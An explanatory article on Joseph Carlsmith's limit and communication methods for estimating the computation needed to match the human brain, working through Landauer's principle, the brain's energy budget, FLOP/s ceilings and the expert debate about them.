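# Carlsmith's Limit and Communication Methods for Estimating the Brain's Computation

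## What the two methods try to estimate

The limit method and the communication method estimate how much computing power is enough to do what a human brain does. Both appear in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The limit method starts from the energy the brain consumes and a physical law about the heat that computation gives off. The communication method starts from the speed at which the brain moves information. Both give their estimates in FLOP/s (floating point operations per second), a common measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic.

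Open Philanthropy wanted such a number to help judge when advanced AI might arrive, which was relevant to its grants for reducing AI risks. Older forecasts, notably those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, tried to predict the year when computer hardware would become "equivalent" to the brain. The basic objection to these forecasts is that the hardware would still need the right software, which might be very hard to write. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used brain estimates differently. In machine learning, training produces the software, and training a system involves running it many times, so the computation needed to run a system helps predict the computation needed to train it. Cotra's 2020 draft report used several biologically based guesses, or "anchors", for the computation needed to train a transformative AI. According to an outline by the research group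 Epoch AI, Cotra assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being much too low.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's cells and signals in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The functional method takes the FLOP/s computers use to approximate what one part of the brain does, such as the retina, and scales that figure up to the whole brain. The limit method gives upper bounds between about 10^19 and 7×10^21 FLOP/s, and the communication method gives 10^14 or less by one calculation and 10^16 to 3×10^17 by another. He put most weight on the mechanistic method, which suggested 10^13 to 10^17, and discussed the communication method only briefly.

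Carlsmith concluded overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he did not use a formula to derive them from the four methods. For scale, the V100, an Nvidia graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4×10^17.

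Carlsmith's estimates come with substantial caveats. He trained in philosophy and describes himself as no expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. The experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and he thought the way he found them plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. He gave weight to their intuitions and to some factual claims he had not verified. His calculations are rough and aggressively rounded, and the science behind them is limited. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their wiring since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

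### Required FLOP/s

A floating point number is a set of significant digits multiplied by a power of some base, as in scientific notation. A floating point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two such numbers. Here, "required FLOP/s" means the FLOP/s sufficient to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software.

A task here is a relationship between inputs and outputs. One of Carlsmith's examples is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, produce code that solves it. Another is to review a *Nature* submission within a week, as well as an average reviewer would. A machine performs the task if it produces the right outputs, whether or not it is conscious or works internally in anything like the way a brain does.

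This quantity may be much larger than the smallest number of FLOP/s that could do the job. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you can study only one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the bridge is steel, which is the case that resembles the brain, the builder first has to work out how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel. Studying the brain can therefore show that a certain number of FLOP/s is enough, but it provides much less evidence about the minimum. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected the two numbers to be close for at least some tasks, on which he thought the brain was close to maximally efficient. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

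Required FLOP/s is the number of floating point operations per second that a computer would need to produce the same outputs as the brain. The concept assumes that a computer could do this, but not that neurons perform floating point operations. Popular accounts often miss this distinction. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a widely read blog post on Cotra's work, reported Carlsmith as concluding that the brain "probably uses" 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The distinction matters particularly for the limit method. If the brain did perform ordinary floating point operations, a limit on its energy would directly limit their number. Without that assumption, getting from energy to FLOP/s requires a separate argument.

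Running a system also takes far less computation than training it. The image classifier ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 operations to label one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. A computer could therefore be fast enough to run a system as capable as a person even if no one had the means to create that system.

For all his figures, Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory to store information and enough bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. He excludes unrealistic amounts, such as a memory large enough to look up every answer in a giant table. Real machines often have too little memory or bandwidth. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A machine rated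 at 10^15 FLOP/s might therefore fall short of the brain even if 10^15 is the right estimate.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Pumps in a neuron's membrane maintain different concentrations of charged particles on its two sides, which produces a voltage across it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage jumps briefly, a jump called a spike, or action potential. The spike travels along the axon, a long projection that branches at its end, to synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and change the voltage of the receiving neuron, usually at one of its branching extensions, called dendrites. Enough input of the right kind makes that neuron spike too.

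In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15 and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spike per neuron per second. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. Many estimates of the brain's computing power start from this count and assign some amount of arithmetic to each arrival. Carlsmith's best guess was that other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical messengers and non-neuronal cells, add little to the total.

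### Why erasing information gives off heat

The limit method rests on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. The atoms in a computer's memory can be in an enormous number of detailed arrangements, which physicists call microstates. The computer ignores almost all of this detail. A logical state is a set of microstates that it treats as the same, such as all those that read as 0.

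A box with a single gas molecule inside and a partition down the middle can serve as a memory. It holds 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and in this example the two are equally likely. Resetting the memory leaves the molecule on the left wherever it began. This merges two possible logical states into one, and the box then contains no record of which state it was in before.

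The thermodynamic entropy of a system with W equally likely microstates is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The reset halves W, because the molecule now has half the space, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At absolute temperature T, this gain requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, which leaves the memory as heat. At body temperature, this is about 3×10^-21 joules. A machine can delay releasing the heat by letting entropy build up elsewhere inside itself, but a finite machine that keeps repeating the operation eventually runs out of room.

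Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy loss only for operations that merge states. Flipping a bit, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0, changes the memory but keeps the two possible states distinct, so the principle sets no minimum for it. The amount of information erased also depends on how likely each input is. Resetting a memory to 0 erases nothing if it always held 0. If it held 0 nine times out of ten, the reset erases about 0.47 of a bit on average, by Claude Shannon's formula for the information in a set of probabilities. This quantity is the memory's logical entropy, and a bit erasure, as Carlsmith uses the idea, is a one-bit drop in it.

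Arithmetic usually merges states, meaning that different inputs give the same output. If a computer multiplies 3 by 4 and keeps only the answer, 12, the inputs can't be recovered, because 2 and 6 would have given the same answer. If it keeps the 3 alongside the 12, it can divide to recover the 4, though this fails when the number it keeps is 0, since 0 times anything is 0. An operation whose input can be recovered from its output is logically reversible, and it erases no bits. However, the computer now has an extra number to store, and if it later wipes that number to free the space, it has only postponed the erasure. Designs for reversible computers avoid this by running parts of the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without wiping it.

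Logical reversibility is a property of the mapping from inputs to outputs, while the physical process that carries out that mapping is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no net entropy. Neither kind of reversibility guarantees the other. An ordinary chip that multiplies two numbers and keeps an input performs a logically reversible operation, but it still heats up because currents flow through resistance. An ideal and extremely slow reset of the molecule in the box would erase a bit but create no net entropy, because it would lower the memory's entropy by k ln 2 and raise that of the surroundings by exactly the same amount. To dissipate much less than kT ln 2 per operation, a machine must erase almost no information and also lose almost no energy in its hardware.

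Carlsmith found that most physicists accept Landauer's principle, though it has had critics. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues tested it using a microscopic particle held in a trap with two wells, which served as a two-state memory. The principle's implications for brains are far more open to dispute.

### Brain figures in use since 2020

Cotra's forecast was the most prominent use of these estimates, and some parts of it have held up better than others. It centred on the 2050s for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls that date no longer plausible, mainly because algorithms improved faster than Cotra expected. She expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the gain was about 200% in the later data he cites. With hardware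 and spending included, effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the expected 3.6-fold.

That leaves the brain figure largely untested. Alexander notes that the model's results barely change if one keeps only the anchor that combines the human brain with tasks lasting hours to days. But a different brain figure would barely change them either. If training computation rises in proportion to the brain estimate, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the forecast by less than two years at the growth rate Cotra expected, and by about one year at the rate that occurred. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had distrusted the anchors from the start, and Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether their average was close to a sensible value because of good design or luck.

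Estimates of the computation needed to copy a brain in detail span an even wider range. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Most of the spread comes from not knowing how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Carlsmith's question is easier in this respect, because a system that only has to match the brain's outputs can leave out any detail that does not affect them.

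Others need an estimate of the brain's computation only as a unit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support and expresses the answer in human brains, at 10^16 FLOP/s each. Humanity's present power consumption, about 2×10^13 watts, would support 2×10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brains, if all of it went to computing at the efficiency Sharma assumes. Sharma gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain and offers the unit as a rough measure, without claiming that this much computation would reproduce a mind. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the same power would support twenty billion brains.

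## Calculating a ceiling from the brain's energy use

The brain runs on a limited supply of power, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. Dividing the power by that minimum gives the maximum number of bits the brain could erase per second, which Carlsmith then converts into FLOP/s. Other physical limits exist, but they are too high to be informative. For example, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram laptop, with its memory in a state resembling a thermonuclear explosion, could perform at most 5×10^50 operations per second.

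### From watts to bit erasures

Most estimates Carlsmith found for the brain's power consumption fall between 10 and 20 watts (joules per second), and he uses 20 as a high end. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello's 1997 figure of 11.2 watts per kilogram gives about 17 watts for a 1.5-kilogram brain.

Estimates of the brain's power use can differ by a factor of two depending on which energy they count. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) estimates 9.6 watts for the whole brain from the glucose it consumes. It counts only the energy that cells capture in ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activity. That is 1,235 of the 2,801 kilojoules that a mole of glucose releases when it burns in oxygen. Counting all 2,801 would raise the estimate to about 22 watts. The energy that never reaches ATP becomes heat before it can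 power any signalling, so 20 watts is a generous allowance for computation.

The calculation uses a temperature of 310 K, or 37°C. The air around a person is usually colder, and each erasure would take less energy at a lower temperature. But Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, argues in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that the relevant temperature is that of the skull and blood, because the brain has to push entropy out through them. The brain has no cold reservoir inside the head, and if it had one, it would soon use it up. Reaching a colder environment directly would require something very exotic, such as exchanging electromagnetic waves with a cold object outside the body. Using a room temperature of 293 K instead would raise the ceiling by only about 6%.

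With these values, the minimum energy per erased bit is:

kT ln 2 = (1.38×10^-23 J/K) × (310 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.97×10^-21 J

Dividing the power by this energy gives the number of erasures:

(20 J/s) ÷ (2.97×10^-21 J per erasure) ≈ 6.7×10^21 erasures per second

Carlsmith rounds this to 7×10^21. A brain that used 10 watts could erase half as many.

### From bit erasures to FLOP/s

The number of FLOP/s this allows depends on how many bits each floating point operation erases. Carlsmith calculates this number for an idealised computer that runs on 20 watts at 310 K and uses only Landauer's minimum energy for each bit it erases. If each operation erased one bit, the computer could perform 7×10^21 FLOP/s.

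Ordinary arithmetic erases more than that. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so unless the computer saves some of the input, it loses at least 8 bits (assuming all inputs are equally likely). This lowers the ceiling to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites a 2011 comparison of digital multipliers by Hänninen and colleagues, in which the most efficient design erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers that is 512 bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

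He also derives a ceiling from ATP, without using Landauer's principle. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, or 1.1×10^-19 joules, which is 36 times the minimum for erasing a bit. On 20 watts, the brain could split at most about 2×10^20 molecules per second. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the cortex consumes 3.4×10^21 molecules per minute and accounts for 44% of the brain's energy use, which implies 1.3×10^20 per second for the whole brain, the same order of magnitude. If the brain uses at least one ATP molecule for whatever a FLOP would replace, about 10^20 FLOP/s is enough.

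| Assumption about one FLOP | Energy per FLOP | Ceiling on 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| It erases one bit | 3×10^-21 J | 7×10^21 FLOP/s |
| It works on 8-bit numbers and erases 8 bits | 2.4×10^-20 J | about 10^21 FLOP/s |
| It replaces something that costs the brain one ATP | 1.1×10^-19 J | about 10^20 FLOP/s |
| It runs on an 8-bit digital multiplier and erases 512 bits | 1.5×10^-18 J | about 10^19 FLOP/s |

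More wasteful arithmetic lowers the ceiling. The multiplier figure also depends strongly on precision, because the number of erased bits grows with the square of the number of digits. The same formula gives a ceiling of 5×10^19 for 4-bit multiplication and 8×10^17 for 32-bit.

Carlsmith gives little weight to the 10^19 figure because it assumes that the brain is as wasteful as one kind of human-made circuit. He cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who estimated in 1998 that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit but only 4 to 8 in an analog one, which represents numbers as the sizes of electric currents. Adding is even simpler in an analog circuit, since two currents add when their wires meet. If the brain works similarly, it may erase far fewer than 512 bits for each useful operation, and the true ceiling would be well above 10^19.

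Another method is to divide the brain's power by the energy that a known biological event uses. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) recounts a 1989 calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who assumed 10 watts of usable power. Merkle divided it by 5×10^-15 joules, the energy needed to move a spike past one of the regular gaps in an axon's insulation, and got 2×10^15 such events per second. From this he estimated the brain's capacity at 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. Merkle's figure is much lower than any in the table, but it limits only one kind of signalling, while Landauer's principle also covers any computation that biologists haven't discovered.

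### How much of the power to count

The brain uses much of its 20 watts for things other than computation. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% goes to tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins and lipids. Removing that share leaves 12 watts, which lowers the ceiling to 4×10^21 erasures per second. Spikes use about 17% of the energy in grey matter, and one could argue that they carry information without processing it. Also removing 17% of the whole brain's energy would lower the ceiling to 2.9×10^21. Together, these corrections lower the ceiling by less than a factor of three, whereas the assumptions about arithmetic change it by a factor of about 500.

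The ceiling also barely depends on how hard a person is thinking. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) describes a review of studies that tracked glucose consumption and blood flow, conducted by neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory. The review found that a brain working on a task used only about 5% more energy than a brain at rest, or roughly one extra watt. Because a resting brain also processes information, the ceiling should include the energy it uses at rest. The extra watt alone would give only 3×10^20 erasures per second.

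Georgiev and colleagues make a narrower calculation. They estimate that the cerebral cortex uses 4.43 watts, then subtract 0.36 watts for maintaining its neurons' resting voltages and 0.41 watts for the support cells called glia. This leaves 3.66 watts for electrical spikes and the signalling that goes with them. Dividing this by kT ln 2 gives 1.2×10^21 elementary operations per second.

The figure is a sound ceiling on what that power allows. Georgiev and colleagues also conclude that the cortex appears to operate at Landauer's limit, but they assume this in their division, so the result can't demonstrate it. Their physical argument concerns the channels that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. The part of a channel that senses voltage usually has six positively charged sites, and Georgiev and colleagues propose that each hop of a proton between neighbouring sites is one elementary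 operation. They also calculate that moving a single charge across the membrane dissipates 5.94 times Landauer's minimum, which is close to the number of sites. This match doesn't show that each hop erases a bit, or that the bit has any role in thinking.

They also assume that all 3.66 watts go to spiking. They estimate that firing every neuron in the cortex once takes 0.38 joules, so 3.66 watts would let each neuron fire 9.6 times per second. Carlsmith's range for the average rate has a maximum of one spike per second. At that rate, spiking would use 0.38 watts, enough for only 1.3×10^20 erasures per second.

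The lowest budget comes from William Levy and Victoria Calvert's 2021 energy audit in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They separated the energy that cortical neurons use for computation from the energy used for communication, meaning spikes and the release of chemical transmitters. They attributed only 0.1 watts to computation and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. With 0.1 watts, the ceiling falls to 3.4×10^19 erasures per second.

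| Power counted | Watts | Maximum erasures per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, high estimate | 20 | 6.7×10^21 |
| Whole brain without housekeeping | 12 | 4.0×10^21 |
| Energy captured in ATP, whole brain (Georgiev and colleagues) | 9.6 | 3.2×10^21 |
| Cortical spiking (Georgiev and colleagues) | 3.66 | 1.2×10^21 |
| Cortical computation (Levy and Calvert) | 0.1 | 3.4×10^19 |

Levy and Calvert's two categories add up to 3.6 watts, almost exactly what Georgiev and colleagues allow for spiking, so the large gap between their ceilings comes mostly from what each group counts as computation. A ceiling based on 0.1 watts depends on the claim that axons and transmitter release do no computing, and it leaves out everything outside the cortex. A ceiling based on the full 20 watts is much looser, but it holds wherever in the brain the computation happens.

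### Checking a figure by working backwards

Multiplying erasures per second by kT ln 2 gives the power they would need, which is a quick way to catch mistakes. Carlsmith's 7×10^21 erasures come to 20.8 watts, which matches his starting figure apart from rounding. The 1.2×10^21 operations of Georgiev and colleagues come to 3.6 watts, as expected. The 10^22 in Open Philanthropy's notes on Riedel would need 30 watts, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

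Sandberg gives a limit of 1.6×10^22 irreversible operations per second for a 20-watt brain, but that many erasures would need 47 watts. He divided 20 watts by 1.3×10^-21 joules, less than half the correct minimum energy per erasure. Carlsmith mentions the discrepancy in a note and attributes it to Sandberg's value for Landauer's limit. Sandberg most likely used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), since kT times 0.301 at body temperature is 1.29×10^-21 joules. The error makes his limit 2.3 times too high.

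The same value affects another of Sandberg's calculations, but makes little difference there. He used a result from a simple mathematical model of neurons, in which the network loses roughly one bit of information per neuron with each spike. At 10^11 spikes per second across the brain, that is 10^11 bits per second. He calculated that erasing them takes at least 1.3×10^-10 watts, but the correct figure is 3×10^-10 watts. With either figure, the brain uses about 100 billion times more power than this erasure requires.

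The error matters more when Sandberg compares his limit with the computation needed to simulate a brain. He divides the 1.6×10^22 operations among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, which allows 20 million per synapse per second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed set of equations for a neuron's changing voltage, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s for one small piece of a neuron. Running it for every synapse would therefore use about one-seventeenth of the limit. With the correct value, each synapse gets 8.4 million operations per second, and the simulation uses one-seventh of the limit. If each operation erased 8 bits, an ideal 20-watt computer could run this simulation under Sandberg's limit but not under the corrected one.

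### Whether Landauer's formula fits the brain

Working backwards tests only the arithmetic. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised doubts about the formula itself. Landauer's original formula describes a memory with two equally likely states and surroundings at one fixed temperature (a single heat bath). Physicists have since derived a more general version that also covers noisy computations.

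The brain doesn't meet the conditions of the original formula. It is an open system that stays far from equilibrium, taking in new information and performing many computations at once. Its total entropy changes little over time, because new inputs raise it while computations lower it. Landauer's principle applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, but nobody knows how to divide the brain's activity into such steps.

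Wolpert also pointed out that bits in the brain are correlated, even over long distances. If two bits always have the same value, resetting both removes only one bit of entropy, so the minimum energy is that of a single erasure. The brain could therefore reset more than 7×10^21 correlated bits per second without breaking physical law. Carlsmith's ceiling still holds, because he defines an erasure as a one-bit drop in entropy, but counting the memory elements that the brain resets can overstate the number of erasures.

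The formula also assumes one heat bath, but the brain has several. A system in contact with several baths needs a different formula, and Wolpert did not estimate how much this would change the result. Temperature differences alone would matter little, since a change of three degrees alters kT by only 1%.

He thought a rigorous version of the calculation would take a large research project. The tools for it come from stochastic thermodynamics, which studies the energy and entropy of systems far from equilibrium. In *Is Stochastic Thermodynamics the Key to Understanding the Energy Costs of Computation?* (2024), Wolpert and colleagues, who count brains as computers, argue that the older theory, built around infinitely slow processes, leaves out basic features of real computers. For example, real computers work in finite time and have limits on which parts can interact.

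Despite these objections, Wolpert accepted Carlsmith's calculation as a first-pass upper bound on the brain's bit erasures. It applies directly to a simplified brain that does one computation at a time, with new inputs restoring the entropy before each one. He said the estimate couldn't be published in a physics journal but might be publishable in a popular science journal. Riedel was more confident, and found it very convincing that the brain erases no more than about 10^22 bits per second. Wolpert thought anyone who believes that replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s should at least have to answer this argument.

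## Does the energy ceiling limit the FLOP/s required?

Landauer's principle limits the brain to erasing about 7×10^21 bits per second on 20 watts. This does not directly limit the FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain, because a computation can take many steps and erase very little. For example, factoring the product of two primes loses no information, because only one pair of primes produces that number, but factoring a large number takes a huge amount of arithmetic.

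Carlsmith illustrates the gap by adding mortar to his bridge comparison. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build a new one. If it is steel, the mortar limit is much less useful for estimating how many bricks the new one needs, because a piece of steel might need hardly any mortar and still do the work of many bricks. The mortar stands for erased bits, the bricks for FLOPs, and the steel for whatever operations the brain actually performs.

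The energy ceiling limits the FLOP/s required if two premises are true. The erasure premise is that a basic useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average. The replacement premise is that one FLOP is enough, on average, to reproduce what matters about such an operation. Together, they imply that the FLOP/s required cannot exceed the brain's erasures per second. Carlsmith also considers replacing the erasure premise with a weaker one, that a useful operation dissipates at least 0.69 kT (kT ln 2), whether or not it erases anything. Combined with the replacement premise, this dissipation premise gives the same ceiling of 7×10^21 FLOP/s.

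The replacement premise is generous in one respect, since a single FLOP consists of many simpler logic steps. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel accepted the premise provided that the brain performs digital or analog computation that a digital computer can simulate with modest overhead. He gave a small probability to this being false and said he would be fairly shocked if it were. David Wolpert was more cautious, noting in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that the brain's biochemistry may directly perform operations that are hard to simulate in silicon. Emulating a brain would then take much more computation than reimplementing what it computes.

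### Do useful operations erase bits?

Most of the disagreement is about the erasure premise. Riedel supports it by pointing to ordinary software, which uses many irreversible steps, and to perception. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons scatter off it towards the eye, and the brain has to discard almost all of the detail they carry to decide whether to dodge left or right.

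Perception is good evidence that the brain erases bits, but weak evidence that it erases one per operation. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar that the retina receives 36 billion bits per second and sends on 20 million. Erasing the rest would use only about one 200-billionth of the erasures the ceiling allows. The erasure premise holds only if the brain also erases bits in the steps between seeing the rock and dodging it.

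Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, thought such steps normally do erase bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), he expected roughly one erasure per operation in computing systems generally, because computers don't usually perform many complicated steps on one bit, then erase it before moving on to another. He acknowledged that a system could transform something like an image in complicated ways without erasing anything, but thought this would raise the computation required by only a small factor.

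The main objection is that erasure is avoidable. A simple procedure converts any computation into logically reversible steps, and Riedel put the slowdown at no more than two to three times for large computations. Paul Christiano went further in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), seeing no reason to treat irreversible operations as the default. If biology has reversible components, brains may have used them from the start and never needed conversion.

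Christiano's example is a hypothetical protein that multiplies matrices. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes about two million FLOPs. If the matrix is unitary, meaning it preserves lengths and has an inverse, the multiplication erases no information. Christiano argued that unitary matrices are just as useful for deep learning as other matrices, so Landauer's principle alone cannot rule out such a protein. Kaplan did not think unitary matrices were a helpful example of what a brain could be doing.

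Wolpert had a more basic objection to reversible computing. He thought that reusing the computer requires erasing both the old input and the record kept for undoing the work, which cancels the energy saving. Riedel was sceptical of objections based on inputs and outputs, because most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate results, which a machine can clear by running backwards. If Riedel is right, a reversible machine could perform many operations for each bit it erases, and the erasure premise would depend on how brains happen to work. Carlsmith found the premise fairly plausible but did not think the arguments about algorithms were decisive.

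### How much energy do the brain's operations use?

The dissipation premise avoids this dispute. By the standard of 0.69 kT, the brain's known parts are extremely inefficient. Carlsmith collects several figures:

| Process | Energy |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, at Landauer's minimum | 0.69 kT |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | about 25 kT |
| A synapse or cell registering one bit (1998 estimate) | 10^5 to 10^8 kT |
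| A V100 performing one FLOP | about 7×10^8 kT |
| One spike in the cortex | 10^10 to 10^11 kT |

The V100 uses about a billion times Landauer's minimum of 0.69 kT for each FLOP, so engineers would need a billionfold improvement on that chip to perform the reversible equivalent of a FLOP for less than the minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank, a reversible computing specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, said that the existing systems closest to this goal were rudimentary ones such as simple oscillators, and that the hardest problem was making reversible processes fast without losing more energy. He estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

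The brain also seems unlikely to be such a machine. Its signals depend on diffusion, which increases entropy, whereas reversible computing engineers can use inertia to carry a signal at close to the speed of light with very little loss. Kaplan added that the brain generates waste heat by making its signals large enough to stand out from noise. Riedel pointed out that even the nerve signal to kick a leg uses far more energy than the Landauer minimum for the few bits it carries.

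Inefficient hardware also weakens the case that evolution would have favoured reversible logic. If an operation dissipates 250 kT, avoiding the erasure of one bit saves at most 0.3% of that energy. Riedel made this argument about conventional computers, which dissipate thousands of kT per operation and so would gain almost nothing from reversible logic. Christiano suggested that brains used reversible components from the start. Evolution would then not have had to switch to them, but the components would still have to be extraordinarily efficient.

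Christiano was very willing to bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules, or about 250 kT, to do the work of one FLOP. With Carlsmith's maximum of 2×10^20 ATP molecules per second, this gives a ceiling of 2×10^19 FLOP/s. No physical law requires 10 molecules per FLOP, so the ceiling depends on Christiano's judgment about biology.

Some biological processes are much more efficient than spikes. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Kempes and colleagues that puts protein synthesis only about ten times above Landauer's bound. Wolpert, a co-author, told Open Philanthropy that the gap was about a hundredfold, and expected neurons to be much less efficient. Even if the brain spent all 20 watts on operations that each used ten times Landauer's minimum, it could perform only 7×10^20 per second, which is below the ceiling. Only operations that use less than 0.69 kT would violate the dissipation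 premise.

Frank thought some processes in the brain might dissipate less than kT per operation and still do something useful for cognition. His candidates included chemical reactions close to equilibrium that keep conditions inside a cell stable, and gradual changes related to learning. There was no positive evidence for such effects, but none that ruled them out. As a first assumption, Frank expected them to add little to the work of simulating a brain. He leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model of cognition could omit them, though he stressed that he was no expert on neural computation.

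### Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s. His main reasons were that the experts were confident in the premises, which he also found plausible, and that other methods generally gave lower figures. He thought 10^21 and even 10^20 FLOP/s were probably more than enough too.

However, he did not regard 7×10^21 as a hard physical limit. He found the hardware arguments most persuasive, and they infer the number of operations from the energy each one uses, without counting erased bits. Because these arguments do not rely on Landauer's principle, they give 0.69 kT no special status. If the evidence shows that useful operations each use hundreds of kT, the ceiling should be hundreds of times lower. But 7×10^21 could be too low if some useful operations use only 0.01 kT, which would not violate Landauer's principle as long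 as they erased almost nothing.

The limit method is therefore most useful against very high estimates. Kaplan thought the brain's actual computation was many orders of magnitude below the ceiling, and compared the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. But he considered it a helpful answer to people who say we have no idea how much computation the brain performs, or who think matching the brain requires a very detailed biophysical simulation.

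### Is the brain close to physical limits?

Writers later debated, mostly on the online forum LessWrong, how much better than the brain a computer could be. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is already near the practical limits for conventional computers. If so, hardware would have little room to improve after AI matched the brain, which Cannell took as a reason to expect slower progress from then on. Eliezer Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, reasoning that neurons pump thousands of charged particles across their membranes to send a single signal.

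Cannell first pointed out that a memory needs an energy barrier between its 0 and its 1, or random heat will flip it. In the simplest model, the chance of an accidental flip is e^(-E/kT) for a barrier of energy E. A barrier of kT ln 2, Landauer's minimum, gives a chance of one half, which makes the memory useless. Reducing the chance to one in 10^15 takes about 35 kT, or 50 times as much energy. Cannell also argued that synapses do analog multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that moving bits along wires uses much of a computer's energy.

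One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* replied that a machine can use a lot of energy to represent a bit but dissipate only a little of it when deleting the bit. This is thermodynamically correct. A higher energy barrier makes a memory more reliable, but a machine that raises and lowers the barrier slowly can recover most of the energy. Another commenter called Cannell's model of wires non-physical because it treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each using its own energy. Cannell answered that the model correctly predicts the capacitance of real wires, their ability to store charge. But thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy dissipated in moving a bit unchanged, so matching existing wires would not make the model a fundamental limit.

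*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, takes the opposing view. The two sides were partly using different limits, since Cannell's was for conventional, irreversible machines. Neither position raises Carlsmith's ceiling. If each reliable operation must dissipate 35 kT, 20 watts allows at most about 1.3×10^20 operations per second. If the brain is a million times less efficient than Landauer's minimum, it erases at most about 7×10^15 bits per second. But an efficiency figure can't independently establish how much the brain computes, because calculating it requires assuming how many operations the brain performs.

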